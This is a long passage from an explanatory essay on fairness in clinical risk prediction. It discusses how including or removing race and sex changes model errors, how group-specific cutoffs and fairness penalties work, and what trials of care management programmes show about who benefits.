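Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, conclude that leaving race out can disadvantage minority patients, though their results are more mixed. They studied 4,230 patients in a Californian health system who had surgery for colorectal cancer between 2008 and 2013. Within three years, the cancer returned in 13.8% of Black patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients, 12.5% of Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients and 9.5% of White patients.

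The researchers compared a model without race with one that added race and let its effect vary by cancer stage. Patients with a predicted risk above 5% counted as high-risk.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrences missed, without race | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Recurrences missed, with race | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| False alarms, without race | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% |
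| False alarms, with race | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% |
| Net benefit, without race | 62.7% | 72.5% | 65.2% | 65.7% |
| Net benefit, with race | 60.4% | 70.9% | 66.2% | 67.5% |

The false alarm rate is the share of patients without a recurrence whom the model flagged. Net benefit combines false alarms and missed recurrences, weighted according to the 5% cutoff, and is given as a percentage of what a perfect model could achieve.

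Adding race mostly replaced one kind of error with another. It raised minority patients' scores, so the model missed fewer of their recurrences but flagged many more of these patients needlessly. The reverse happened for White patients. Calibration for Black patients improved markedly, but net benefit fell for Black and White patients, rose for Hispanic and Asian patients, and fell overall from 65.4% to 64.6%. For Hispanic patients, giving everyone intensive follow-up would have produced a net benefit of 67.5%, higher than any of the models achieved.

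None of the differences in net benefit is large, and the study included only 554 Black patients, fewer than 80 of whom had a recurrence within three years. Khor and colleagues also tried letting race change the weight of every feature, and fitting a separate model for each group. Both versions had a lower overall AUC (0.73 instead of 0.75), and the first was noticeably worse calibrated. Zink and colleagues could estimate an interaction with some confidence because they allowed only one and had tens of thousands of participants. A small health system that lets race change the weight of every feature may be fitting noise.

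### Replacing race with something better

Race predicts illness only because it is correlated with things such as income, neighbourhood, past treatment and exposure to discrimination, which records describe poorly or not at all. Critics, including Vyas and colleagues, also point out that racial categories are a poor guide to genes. In *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023) recommend that algorithms use social and environmental factors instead of using race as a proxy for biology. Manski and colleagues agree that direct measures could make race unnecessary, but argue that doctors should use race until such measures are available.

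Developers can test part of this disagreement by adding the proposed substitutes and checking whether the race-unaware model is then calibrated in each group. In the diabetes study, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues added ten more features, including waist size, family history, income, insurance and whether people could afford enough food, but the calibration gaps between groups remained. In kidney medicine, replacing race in the equations with a second blood test was more successful.

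The PREVENT equations, which the American Heart Association released in 2023 to estimate the risk of cardiovascular disease, are the most prominent attempt to substitute other features for race. They leave out race, which the equations they replaced had used, and include an index of social deprivation for the patient's zip code. Their developers report that the predictions are suitably calibrated for Black patients.

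The switch to PREVENT would still affect treatment. In their review, Coots and colleagues cite an estimate that about 17 million US adults would lose eligibility for statins or blood pressure drugs, including a larger proportion of Black adults than White adults. The estimate can't isolate the effect of removing race, because the label, the features and the data all changed together. The older equations overestimated risk in every group, partly because fewer people smoke now and preventive care has improved. Many of the 17 million may therefore not have needed the drugs, and most were probably close to the cutoff. PREVENT also adds heart failure to the label, which the older equations left out and which is more common among Black people.

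An area index gives everyone in a zip code the same value, rich or poor, so it captures only part of what race was a proxy for. It is safer in PREVENT, which predicts heart attacks, strokes and heart failure, than it would be in a cost model, where living in a poor area may predict both low spending and high need.

Developers do not always run the test. Calculators that estimate a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean used to include race, and gave Black and Hispanic women lower chances than White women. Critics suspected that these lower estimates led doctors to discourage the women from trying. The developers produced a version without race that was about as accurate overall, but according to Coots and colleagues they did not report its accuracy for each group. The colorectal cancer example shows that overall accuracy can stay almost the same while one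 group's predictions become much worse.

### When the training patients are unusual

Even with a sound label, a model can misjudge risk if the patients in its training data differ from the patients it will score. The American Heart Association's Get With The Guidelines heart failure score predicts whether a patient admitted with heart failure will die in hospital, and doctors use it to help decide who gets intensive or specialist care. Death is one of the most reliable labels in medicine, but Black patients in the training data died less often than other patients, so the score, which includes race, gives them a lower risk. Critics worry that this directs scarce care away from them.

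Coots and colleagues suggest that unequal access may explain the lower death rate. Patients who had already seen one of a hospital's cardiologists as outpatients were much more likely to get into its cardiology service, and earlier studies found racial disparities in who had seen one. The Black patients who reached specialist care may therefore have been treated unusually well. If so, the score could be accurate for similar patients but underestimate the risk of death for Black patients at a safety-net hospital, which treats many people who are poor or uninsured.

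This explanation is plausible but unproven, and the lower risk could be real. A hospital can check by comparing predicted and actual deaths among its own Black patients before it relies on the score. A care management developer faces the same issue if the training data cover only people who regularly attend clinics, because the weight on race will describe only those people.

### Extra points for women on the liver waiting list

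Adding sex as a feature can correct an underestimate when the same laboratory result means something different for women and men. In the United States, patients waiting for a liver transplant get priority largely according to their MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), which estimates the risk of dying within three months without a transplant. One of its inputs is creatinine, a waste product from muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Women have less muscle on average, so a woman with the same creatinine reading as a man tends to have worse kidney function. Earlier versions of the score did not adjust for this difference and understated women's risk.

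MELD 3.0, which the national transplant network adopted in July 2023, adds 1.33 points for women. In patients with normal albumin (a blood protein), creatinine contributes 11.14 × ln(creatinine) to the score, so the extra points have the same effect as a creatinine reading about 13% higher:

11.14 × ln(1.127) = 1.33

The case for a group feature is unusually strong here because the label is death, the reason for the difference is well understood, and the correction is small and easy to inspect. The correction is still an average, so a muscular woman gets the same points as a frail one. It also can't remove every disadvantage that women face on the waiting list. Women are shorter on average, and many donor livers are too large for them, however accurately the score predicts their risk.

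## Setting different cutoffs for different groups

A health system that buys a risk score usually can't retrain the model, but it can decide how high a patient must score to get help. If the score understates one group's need, the health system can lower the cutoff for that group. For example, a Black patient might qualify at the 93rd percentile and a White patient at the 98th, without any change to the model's label, features or weights.

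### Lowering a cutoff or raising a score

Let m(s) be the average number of chronic conditions among Black patients with score s, and suppose that m(s) rises with s. The health system wants to admit Black patients at any score where they average at least h conditions. It can do this by recalibrating, which means replacing each Black patient's score s with m(s) and using h as the cutoff. Or it can leave the scores alone, find the score t at which Black patients average exactly h conditions, and use t as their cutoff. Since m(t) = h and m(s) rises with s, the two methods admit the same people:

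m(s) ≥ h if and only if s ≥ t

The straight-line cost model from the 2019 case, in which White patients with H conditions cost a + bH and equally sick Black patients cost d less, gives an idea of the size of the change. If the score predicts cost correctly, the cutoffs that admit both groups at h conditions are:

White cutoff: a + bh

Black cutoff: a + bh − d

Subtracting d from the cutoff for Black patients has the same effect as adding d to every Black patient's score. In the hospital's data, d averaged $1,801 a year. Real costs don't rise in a straight line, so the right adjustment near the top of the range could be quite different. A hospital should estimate it from patients with scores near its own cutoff.

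A single cutoff can treat groups differently. Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues define the *implied threshold* in *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) as the average outcome among people who score exactly at the cutoff. In the 2019 audit, the implied threshold at the 97th percentile was 3.8 conditions for White patients and 4.8 for Black patients.

Lung cancer screening is another example. Landy, Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models*, removed race from a model that predicts death from lung cancer. Without it, the model predicted 72% as many deaths as occurred among African American people (95% interval 52% to 100%). At that ratio, a cutoff of 1% on the model's scale corresponds to an actual risk of about 1.4% for African American people.

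When a programme has several cutoffs, recalibrating the score is more convenient than adjusting each cutoff by group. The audited hospital had two cutoffs, at the 97th and 55th percentiles. A recalibrated score works at both and gives the doctor a more accurate number.

When the score is accurate and the health system wants to admit more of a group for another reason, moving the cutoff is better than changing the score. Coots and colleagues make this point about kidney transplants. Older equations estimated better kidney function for Black patients than for otherwise similar patients, and many hospitals responded by calculating every patient's estimate as if the patient were White. That made Black patients look sicker than they probably were, which could help them qualify for a transplant but could also lead to wrong diagnoses and unnecessary treatment. A separate rule for allocating kidneys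 would have avoided those harms.

Neither method changes how patients are ranked within a group. If the score predicts cost, a lower cutoff for Black patients still tends to admit those with good access to care ahead of sicker ones without it. Relabelling can correct that ranking. If m(s) doesn't rise steadily, so that some patients with higher scores are healthier on average, no single cutoff for the group will pick out its sickest members.

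The health system also needs enough health data to estimate m(s) near the cutoff. Over three years, the audited hospital had roughly 530 Black patient-years in its top 3%. A small clinic might have a few dozen, too few to place the cutoff with any precision.

### How the swap simulation works

Obermeyer and colleagues used the idea of a shifting margin to measure how much the cost score had disadvantaged Black patients. Their simulation starts with everyone above a given cutoff and then:

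1. Takes a White patient above the cutoff and a Black patient below it.
2. Compares how many chronic conditions the two patients have.
3. Gives the place to the Black patient if the Black patient is sicker.
4. Repeats this until the White and Black patients at the margin are equally ill.

(The paper prints the condition for a swap as Hᵢ > Hⱼ, with i the White patient. This makes sense only if H means good health, although elsewhere it counts illnesses.)

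The procedure raised the Black share at every cutoff above the median. At the 97th percentile, the share rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. If the top 3% of the sample's 100,009 patient-years qualified, there would be about 3,000 places, and Black patients would hold about 530 of them before the swaps and 1,395 afterwards. The proportion of Black patient-years that qualified would rise from 4.5% to 11.7%, and the White proportion would fall from 2.8% to 1.8%.

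No hospital could use the simulation as an enrolment rule, because it relies on illnesses observed afterwards. This is also partly why its result is so much higher than the 26.7% from relabelling. A hospital could instead use past years' data to calculate the average number of conditions at each score for each group, then set the two cutoffs where the averages match. This would probably move fewer places, because a cutoff admits every Black patient above it, including the healthy ones, whereas the simulation checked each patient's actual illnesses before making a swap.

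### What should the cutoffs make equal?

The swap simulation aims for equal need at the margin, but a health system could also choose cutoffs that select the same share of each group, or that miss the same share of each group's sick patients. With t_B and t_W as the cutoffs for Black and White patients, the conditions are:

Equal need at the margin: E[Y | s = t_B, B] = E[Y | s = t_W, W]

Equal selection rates: P(s ≥ t_B | B) = P(s ≥ t_W | W)

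Equal false negative rates: P(s < t_B | Y = 1, B) = P(s < t_W | Y = 1, W)

In the last condition, Y = 1 means that the patient has the illness, and the *false negative rate* is the share of patients with the illness whom the rule does not select.

For a given risk score and number of places, a program reaches the most illness when it sets the two groups' cutoffs so that patients at both cutoffs have equal need. Suppose the last White patient admitted has four conditions and the first Black patient turned away has five. Giving the place to the Black patient instead reaches one more condition. Swaps like this increase the total until need at the two cutoffs is equal.

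A similar result holds when there is no limit on places and the question is simply whom to treat. Bakalar and colleagues consider a doctor choosing which patients should have chemotherapy, and add up the harm from both kinds of mistake:

cost(t) = FP(t) + c × FN(t)

FP is the number of people treated who don't have cancer, FN is the number with cancer who go untreated, and c is how much worse the second mistake is. Raising the cutoff slightly excludes n more people. If a share p of them have cancer, this avoids n(1 − p) unnecessary treatments and misses np cancers. The two effects balance when 1 − p = cp, which gives:

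p = 1 / (1 + c)

If missing a cancer is four times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily, the doctor should treat people whose risk is above 20%. This cutoff depends on the relative harm of the two mistakes, not on the size of the group or the spread of risk within it. The right cutoff on actual risk is therefore the same for every group, as long as both mistakes do the same harm in each.

A group's selection rate and false negative rate depend on everyone in the group, not only the people near the cutoff. When one group contains more high-risk people, a single accurate cutoff will select more of that group. Lung cancer risk often differs between groups in this way. *Risk Model–Based Lung Cancer Screening and Racial and Ethnic Disparities* (Choi, Ding and colleagues, 2023) followed 105,261 people who had smoked. Within six years, 2.2% of African American participants developed lung cancer,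 compared with 1.5% of White participants and 0.7% of Latino participants. A rule that selected the same share of each group would ignore those differences.

### One cutoff or four for lung cancer screening

Coots and colleagues use risk estimates for participants in the National Lung Screening Trial to calculate what each target would require. The recommended cutoff for a scan is a 2% risk of lung cancer.

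| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected with a single 2% cutoff | 62% | 74% | 36% | 35% |
| Cutoff needed to select 62% of each group | 2.0% | about 2.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| False negative rate with a single 2% cutoff | 13% | 10% | 44% | 28% |
| Cutoff needed for false negative rates of about 15% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 1.3% |

Equal selection rates would raise the cutoff for Black people from 2% to 2.6%. About 12% of Black people have a risk in that range and would lose a scan they could expect to benefit from. Equal false negative rates would also raise the cutoff for Black people, though by less. Meanwhile, about a quarter of Hispanic and Asian people would become eligible with risks between 1.2% and 2%. At those risks, the expected harm from scans, such as complications from a biopsy that finds nothing, outweighs the expected benefit. Coots and colleagues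 conclude that equalising either rate can harm people in every group.

The direction of the argument is right, but the losses per person are fairly small. If a 2% risk is the break-even point and finding a cancer is always worth the same, the gain from a scan, measured in units of what the scan costs the patient, is:

gain = 50 × risk − 1

A Black person with a 2.5% risk loses 0.25 units by not getting a scan, and a Hispanic person with a 1.3% risk loses 0.35 units by getting one. As in the diabetes example, the people affected are close to the cutoff, although equal rates would change many more decisions.

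In a care management programme, regular calls from a nurse are unlikely to hurt a patient who doesn't need them, but they take up a place that a sicker patient could have had. In the 2019 audit, equal selection rates would have cut Black patients' share of the automatically identified group to about 12%, as would removing all racial information from the score.

### The case for equal rates

People who favour equal selection rates often doubt that need is measured correctly. The selection rate is the only one of the three measures that doesn't require an outcome, so errors in the label can't distort it. False negative rates can be badly misleading when doctors miss illness in one group. Suppose 100 people in a group are ill but the records show only 60 of them, and a programme takes 45 of those 60 and 5 of the other 40. The false negative rate calculated from the records is 25%, but the real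 one is 50%. A health system with no reliable health data could reasonably use equal selection rates to check that a score isn't excluding a group. Using them as a target, though, means assuming that the groups are equally sick.

A high false negative rate can also mean that a rule uses the wrong information. The national guideline for lung cancer screening uses pack-years, the number of packs smoked per day multiplied by years of smoking. According to *Pack-Year Smoking History*, the 2021 version would have made 74% of White lung cancer patients in one large cohort eligible for screening, but only 58% of Black patients. Landy and colleagues note that African American smokers tend to smoke less but have a higher risk of lung cancer. An earlier proposal narrowed the gap by setting the cutoff at 20 pack-years for African American people and 30 for White people. *Pack-Year Smoking History* instead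 proposes requiring 20 years of smoking, regardless of the number of cigarettes per day, which would have made more than 80% of patients in each group eligible.

That proposal closes the gap by changing the feature and applies the same rule to everyone. But any rule can catch more cancers by screening more people, so the number of extra scans also matters.

Landy and colleagues used LYFS-CT, a model that predicts how many days of life a person would gain from three annual scans, and kept its single cutoff of 16.2 days for everyone. Under their preferred version, about 6% of Hispanic people who had smoked would be eligible, compared with about 18% of White people. Coots and colleagues are therefore inaccurate when they cite Landy and colleagues as proposing a model that would screen minority groups at rates at least equal to the White rate. Landy and colleagues warn that simply lowering the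 cutoff for some groups "could be a poor strategy" if the people it adds have little to gain.

Among people with the same smoking history and illnesses, the model predicts a 22% higher death rate from all causes for African American people, and so a shorter life expectancy. This lowers the predicted benefit of screening, because someone who is likely to die sooner from another disease has fewer years to gain from surviving lung cancer. Landy and colleagues argue that the difference partly results from poor access to care and from social and economic marginalisation, and that a screening rule shouldn't penalise people for it.

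They therefore had the model calculate each minority patient's benefit a second time, using the life expectancy of a similar White person, and use the higher result. This made another 138,473 African American people eligible, an increase of 13%, and nobody lost eligibility. The original model estimated that the newly eligible people would gain an average of 15.5 days, just short of the cutoff. In effect, the method slightly lowers the cutoff for people excluded by the race term in the life expectancy calculation.

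The method works only if developers choose carefully which part of the prediction to change. When Landy and colleagues also substituted White race in the calculation of lung cancer risk, no additional African American people became eligible, because the substitution lowered their estimated cancer risk. The change added 270,941 Hispanic and Asian people, who would gain just under 14 days of life on average.

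*Individual- and Group-Level Disparities Between Racial and Ethnic Groups* (Young, Katki and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same team, compared the options directly. It applied LYFS-CT to a national survey representing 44 million people aged 50 to 80 who had ever smoked. In this table, "gainable life" is the total life a group would gain if all of its members in that population had the scans.

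| | Hispanic | Asian | White | African American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible with one cutoff of 16.2 days | 7% | 9% | 20% | 27% |
| Gainable life gained with that cutoff | 26% | 35% | 54% | 60% |
| Cutoff for 36% of each group to be eligible | 5.2 days | 5.6 days | 9.5 days | 12.4 days |
| Cutoff to gain 65% of each group's gainable life | 6.5 days | 7.3 days | 12.6 days | 13.8 days |

With equal eligibility, an African American person who would gain 11 days of life from screening couldn't have it, but a White person who would gain 10 days could. The cutoffs for equal eligibility also brought the groups' shares of gainable life close together, at 70% to 74%. So in this case the two group-level aims are nearly compatible, but both conflict with treating individuals alike.

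Gaining the same share of each group's gainable life also requires many more scans in the groups with less to gain. With the single cutoff, 164 Hispanic people or 128 African American people would need screening to gain 10 years of life. With cutoffs that gain 65% of each group's gainable life, 285 Hispanic people or 138 African American people would need screening for the same gain. The calculation assumes that the model is accurate for everyone and that everyone eligible gets screened, although only about 20% currently do.

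Young and colleagues recommend neither approach, but argue that guideline committees should make the value judgement and state which kind of equality they are prioritizing. Coots and colleagues argue against equal rates for screening but are more open to them when a resource is scarce. They accept that policymakers may want some parity in who receives kidneys, even if this sometimes puts a healthier Black patient ahead of a sicker White patient, and ask only that policymakers confront the trade-off directly.

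### Building equal error rates into the training

Instead of adjusting cutoffs afterwards, a developer can train the model to treat groups more equally. The usual method adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total prediction error + λ × gap between groups

The developer chooses which gap to penalise, such as a difference in false negative rates, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. When λ is zero, the model is trained without the penalty.

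In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested whether such penalties help patients. They used US insurance claims for people aged 40 to 75 with no history of cardiovascular disease or statin prescriptions. The models predicted each person's ten-year risk of a heart attack, stroke or fatal heart disease, and patients whose risk was above a cutoff would get a statin. Guidelines use cutoffs of 7.5% and 20%.

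The researchers judged the models by net benefit, which is the reduction in cardiovascular events minus the drawbacks of treatment, measured on the same scale. They estimated that a statin removes 27.5% of a person's risk. With a cutoff of 7.5%, everyone treated would therefore see their risk fall by at least 2.1 percentage points, and preventing one event would require treating at most about 48 people. With a 20% cutoff, the risk would fall by at least 5.5 points, and preventing one event would require treating at most about 18 people.

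The researchers compared ordinary training on everyone with training a separate model for each group, penalizing gaps in accuracy between groups, and concentrating on the group with the worst predictions. Some of these alternatives improved calibration for some groups, and so slightly raised net benefit at the standard cutoffs. But once the researchers adjusted each model's cutoff for its calibration errors, no alternative gave any group more net benefit than ordinary training.

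A second experiment penalised differences in error rates, with the penalty weight λ set at five levels from 0.01 to 10. As λ increased, true and false positive rates became more similar across racial and ethnic groups, as intended, but the AUC fell steadily in every group. At the two lowest levels, calibration improved and net benefit hardly changed. At the two highest, the predictions bunched around the average risk, so the models overestimated risk for low-risk patients and underestimated it for high-risk ones. Net benefit also fell clearly in every group at these levels.

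Adjusting the cutoffs recovered most of that loss, but the gaps in error rates returned to roughly their size under ordinary training, or larger. Much of the penalty's effect had come from shifting the scores so that the standard cutoff no longer matched the intended risk. A developer who wants equal error rates could choose group-specific cutoffs instead, which would be more open and wouldn't make the predictions worse.

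These results are good evidence against using the penalties by default, although they come from one disease and one set of claims data. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah, 2020) had already measured trade-offs between accuracy and several kinds of group fairness. It recommended monitoring models with fairness measures only when developers can relate those measures to the effects of the care the models guide.

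In *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024) discuss the concern that fairness methods "level down", making predictions worse for the groups they serve best instead of improving them for the others. In the statin experiment, strong penalties made predictions worse for every group. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues propose comparing a model's net benefit across groups, and acknowledge that improving health equity may conflict with a health system's other aims.

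Pfohl and colleagues state two conditions for their conclusion, and the 2019 care management programme met neither. The first is that errors in the recorded outcome don't differ between groups. They do differ when the label is cost, so ordinary training followed by a well-chosen cutoff reproduces the label's bias. A fairness penalty based on the same label wouldn't necessarily do better. The 2019 score was already close to calibrated on cost, so penalising calibration gaps in cost would have changed it little.

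The second condition is that doctors can treat everyone above the best cutoff, which a programme with limited places can't do. Pfohl and colleagues point out that if the groups differ in risk, they will probably also miss out on different amounts of benefit, even when the score is equally well calibrated for all of them.

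## Allocating by expected benefit, with more places, or to make up for past loss

Giving a programme's places to the sickest patients rests on the assumption that they will benefit most. Relabelling and group-specific cutoffs that aim for equal need rest on the same assumption. If extra nursing does little for very sick people, a fairer ranking of need will only distribute a small benefit more fairly.

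Let Y be the number of hospital stays a patient has in the coming year, and let x be the patient's features. Then:

need(x) = E[Y | x, without the programme]

benefit(x) = E[Y | x, without the programme] − E[Y | x, with the programme]

If k(x) is the share of those stays that the programme prevents, the two are linked by:

benefit(x) = k(x) × need(x)

When k is the same for everyone, ranking by need and ranking by benefit give the same order. Pfohl and colleagues assumed this for statins, with k fixed at 27.5%. The assumption is reasonable for a drug but much less so for phone calls from a nurse. Suppose the programme would prevent 5% of one patient's 2 expected hospital stays and 25% of another patient's 0.8. The second patient is healthier but would benefit twice as much (0.2 stays prevented, against 0.1).

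### Trials among very sick patients

The Camden Coalition, in one of the poorest cities in the United States, ran the best-known programme of this kind. Its nurses, social workers and health coaches met patients in hospital, visited them at home after discharge and went with them to appointments. In *Health Care Hotspotting*, Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 800 patients to the programme or to usual care. All had at least two chronic conditions and another hospital stay in the previous six months, as well as problems such as homelessness or addiction. About 55% were Black and 30% Hispanic.

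Within 180 days, 62.3% of the programme's patients and 61.7% of the control group were readmitted to hospital. The adjusted difference was 0.8 percentage points (95% interval −6.0 to 7.6). A fall of more than 6 points is therefore unlikely, so k for this outcome is probably below about 10%. In earlier trials, similar programmes cut readmissions by 15% to 45%, mostly among Medicare patients who had used hospitals about half as much. The comparison is rough because the programmes differed in other ways, but it is some evidence against the idea that the neediest patients gain most.

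Camden's patients received an average of 7.6 home visits and 8.8 phone calls, but only 28% had both a home visit within five days of discharge and a doctor's appointment within seven, partly because some patients had no stable housing or phone and doctors had few free slots. *The Camden Coalition Care Management Program Improved Intermediate Care Coordination* (Finkelstein, Cantor and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study, examined whether the programme had failed to coordinate care or whether coordination had failed to keep people out of hospital. The programme did not reduce returns to hospital, but the summary in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economists' trials, reports a 15-point increase in outpatient visits, mainly to primary care, that lasted through the following year.

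The Camden data also show why such programmes had looked so promising. Among the programme's patients, the chance of a hospital stay fell by 38 percentage points between the six months before enrolment and the six months after, but it fell just as steeply in the control group. People enter these programmes during a crisis, and many crises pass without help.

Models that pick patients by spending have the same problem. Duru, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *Care Coordination for High-Need, High-Cost Commercially Insured Patients*, analysed a trial of 93,379 adults in the top 5% of spending who, an insurer's model predicted, would stay there. The control group's costs still fell from about $3,900 a month to about $2,500. Patients offered help, mostly from nurses by phone, cost $60 a month more than the control group (95% interval −$20 to $140) and had no fewer emergency visits or hospital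 stays. Only 26% of them took part, but the researchers also found no benefit among those who joined because of the offer.

Results for Medicaid patients are more mixed. *Impact of Complex Care Management on Spending and Utilization* (Powers, Modarai and colleagues, 2018) reports that a programme led by community health workers reduced spending and hospital stays in a small randomised trial in Memphis. *Intensive Care Management of a Complex Medicaid Population* also reports lower spending in a randomised trial at two academic centres. But in *Utilization by High-Cost, High-Need Medicaid Patients Receiving Social Worker Care Coordination* (2026), a trial of 252 patients in the Boston area, hospital stays rose by about 0.4 per patient relative to the control group, and costs did not fall. That trial is seriously flawed because the researchers left out 49 people who were assigned to the programme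 but never enrolled, so the groups they compared were no longer fully random.

UCLA Health, a Los Angeles health system, had better results when it introduced its programme in one group of clinics after another. According to *Proactive Care Management of AI-Identified At-Risk Patients Decreases Preventable Admissions* (2024), preventable hospital admissions fell by 27% among 3,007 high-risk patients (95% interval 6% to 44%). Total hospital admissions fell by 23% in the high-risk group and 5% in the highest-risk group, but preventable admissions fell more in the highest-risk group. It is unclear which group gained more, because the intervals are wide and the two groups got different kinds of help.

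These trials don't rule out that some programmes help some very sick patients, but they give little reason to assume that a patient's need predicts how much the patient will benefit. A health system that wants to know has to measure the benefit.

### UCLA randomises its most expensive patients

UCLA Health is testing a cost model in a registered trial, *Evaluation of AI Cost Prediction Model to Enroll Patients*, among patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare. Each month the model identifies the 500 patients with the highest predicted costs. Nurses contact a random 250 to offer them a place on the care management programme, and the other 250 wait ten months unless their doctor asks for them to start sooner.

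UCLA aims to include 5,000 patients in the trial. The main outcome is the number of days each patient spends alive and out of hospital in the first 120 days, and the trial also tracks spending, emergency visits and deaths. UCLA registered October 2025 as the date for collecting the final main outcome data and June 2026 as the end of the study. It does not appear to have published results by early December 2026.

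The main outcome is a good choice because it doesn't depend on anyone's bills. If the programme works, the researchers could also check whether patients with more illnesses gained more than patients with higher predicted costs, and whether the benefit differed by race. But everyone in the trial has a high cost score, so the results can't show how much the programme would help a sick patient with low bills, the kind of patient the 2019 audit found the cost score had missed. To learn that, UCLA would have to draw some participants from a ranking by illness.

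### Estimating who benefits

In a randomised trial, the developer can fit one model to the patients who got the programme and another to those who didn't, then subtract:

estimated benefit(x) = predicted stays without the programme − predicted stays with it

The difficulty is that comparing a programme's effect between groups of patients takes a large sample. With n patients split evenly between the programme and the control group, the estimated average effect has variance 4σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the outcome. If the sample is divided into two equal halves, such as sicker and healthier patients, the estimated effect in each half has variance 8σ²/n, so the difference between them has variance 16σ²/n. Detecting that difference therefore takes four times as many patients as detecting an average effect of the same size. The Camden trial could reliably detect an average effect of 9.6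 points with 800 patients, so it would have needed about 3,200 to reliably detect a 9.6-point difference between halves.

Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023), a team that included Coalition staff, reanalysed data on the trial's 800 patients in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*. They trained a model on the programme's patients to predict who would take an active part, using only information from before randomisation, then applied it to both groups and compared similar patients. Among the 20% of patients most likely to take part, 19.0% of those in the programme returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 31.2% of those in the control group.

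These patients had fewer hospital stays in the previous six months than the rest (2.0 against 2.7), though more of them had kidney or lung disease. The result suggests that recent hospital use may be the wrong guide to benefit. But it is based on 156 people and was one of many comparisons, and the difference in readmission rates at 180 days, the trial's original endpoint, could have been due to chance.

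Where a programme enrols everyone above a cutoff and nobody below it, a health system can estimate benefit without a trial. Patients just above and just below the cutoff are nearly identical except that only the former get help, so any jump in outcomes at the cutoff is probably due to the programme. This is a *regression discontinuity* design:

effect at cutoff c = average outcome just above c − average outcome just below c

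The usual version requires the score and the cutoff to stay fixed, but health systems update both. To address this, Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact*, calculate the score each patient would have had under the models and cutoffs in force at other times, then compare patients with similar sets of scores. In their simulated prevention programme, which had room for 30% of patients, the cutoff rose from a 10% risk to about 18% as places filled. They estimated that a referral raised attendance by 24.0 points, and the true figure was 24.7.

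The design would have worked badly at the hospital in the 2019 audit, because doctors made most of the enrolment decisions and didn't follow the score closely. It also measures the benefit only at the cutoff, so it can't show whether the sickest patients gain more or less. But the benefit at the cutoff is the right measure for a health system deciding whether to pay for more places.

### A benefit label can bring in its own bias

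Lung cancer screening shows how ranking by benefit can penalise a group. A model that predicts life gained from screening roughly multiplies two things:

life gained = chance that screening prevents a lung cancer death × years the person would then live

The LYFS-CT screening model predicts a 22% higher death rate for African American people. If death rates stayed constant over time, that would mean about 18% less life remaining. Someone who would gain 18 days from screening at the White death rate would then gain 14.8 days, which is below the model's cutoff of 16.2, even though their chance of dying from lung cancer is the same.

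This differs from the fault in the cost label, where spending was an inaccurate measure of how sick Black patients were. The shorter life expectancy may be real, so better data would not remove the problem. A developer could substitute a White person's life expectancy, as Landy and colleagues did, or count deaths prevented and ignore how long people live afterwards. Counting deaths prevented would treat the two people in the example alike, but it would also give a person of 80 the same claim as a person of 50, which many people would object to.

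Benefit labels for care management can mislead in similar ways. If the label is money saved, a patient whose illness goes untreated will look like a poor candidate because they have few bills to reduce. If the label is hospital stays avoided, the model may count overdue care against a patient. In the Boston trial, medical and surgical admissions rose while avoidable ones didn't, and the researchers think the extra stays may have been overdue care. That is unproven, but if they're right, a model trained on those results would give fewer places to people who had been going without treatment.

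Ranking patients by how likely they are to take part would also change who gets help. In the Camden reanalysis, Black patients made up 55% of the whole sample but 45% of the 20% of patients most likely to take part. Homeless patients made up 9.8% of the sample and 3.8% of that group. A benefit estimate describes a patient's response to one programme. A homeless patient who gets little from scheduled home visits might benefit greatly from a programme that offered housing, so a low estimate may be a reason to change the programme.

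### More places, a lower cutoff and lotteries

A health system can help a group whose need is underestimated, without using race, by adding places and lowering the cutoff for everyone. This is legally and politically simpler than a group-specific cutoff, but an expensive way to compensate for a biased score.

White patients at the audited hospital's upper cutoff had an average of 3.8 conditions. To reach Black patients who were equally ill, the hospital would also have had to take White patients with about 2.8, assuming Black patients still averaged one more condition than White patients with the same score. White patients made up 88% of the sample, so most of the new places would probably have gone to them. Adding places would have reached many more sick Black patients without making the ranking fairer.

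Whether to spend money on places or on a better model depends on how good the model already is. The number of people in severe need whom a programme reaches is:

people reached = places × hit rate

The hit rate is the share of places that go to people in severe need. If a health system has 10,000 members, 1,000 of them in severe need, and 300 places, a hit rate of 40% means the programme reaches 120 of the 1,000. Raising the rate to 50% with a better model would reach another 30. Reaching 30 more by adding places instead would require 100 of them, if 30% of the next people in line were in severe need.

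Now suppose the hit rate is already 80%. Even a perfect model would reach only 60 more people in severe need, and 700 would still go without a place. Adding 300 places would reach 180 more, if 60% of the next people in line were in severe need. Better prediction therefore helps the worst-off most when the current model is poor, and extra places help them more once the model is near its limit.

The 2019 cost score was far from that limit. In the three-label experiment, the 3% of patients with the highest cost scores had 10.5% of the chronic conditions, or 3.5 times their share. The illness model's top 3% had 14.8%. Patients further down the cost ranking are generally healthier, so closing the gap of 4.3 percentage points with the cost score would take places for at least another 1.2% of patients (4.3 / 3.5). That is 41% more places, with the nurses to staff them, to get the same result as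 changing the label, which costs very little.

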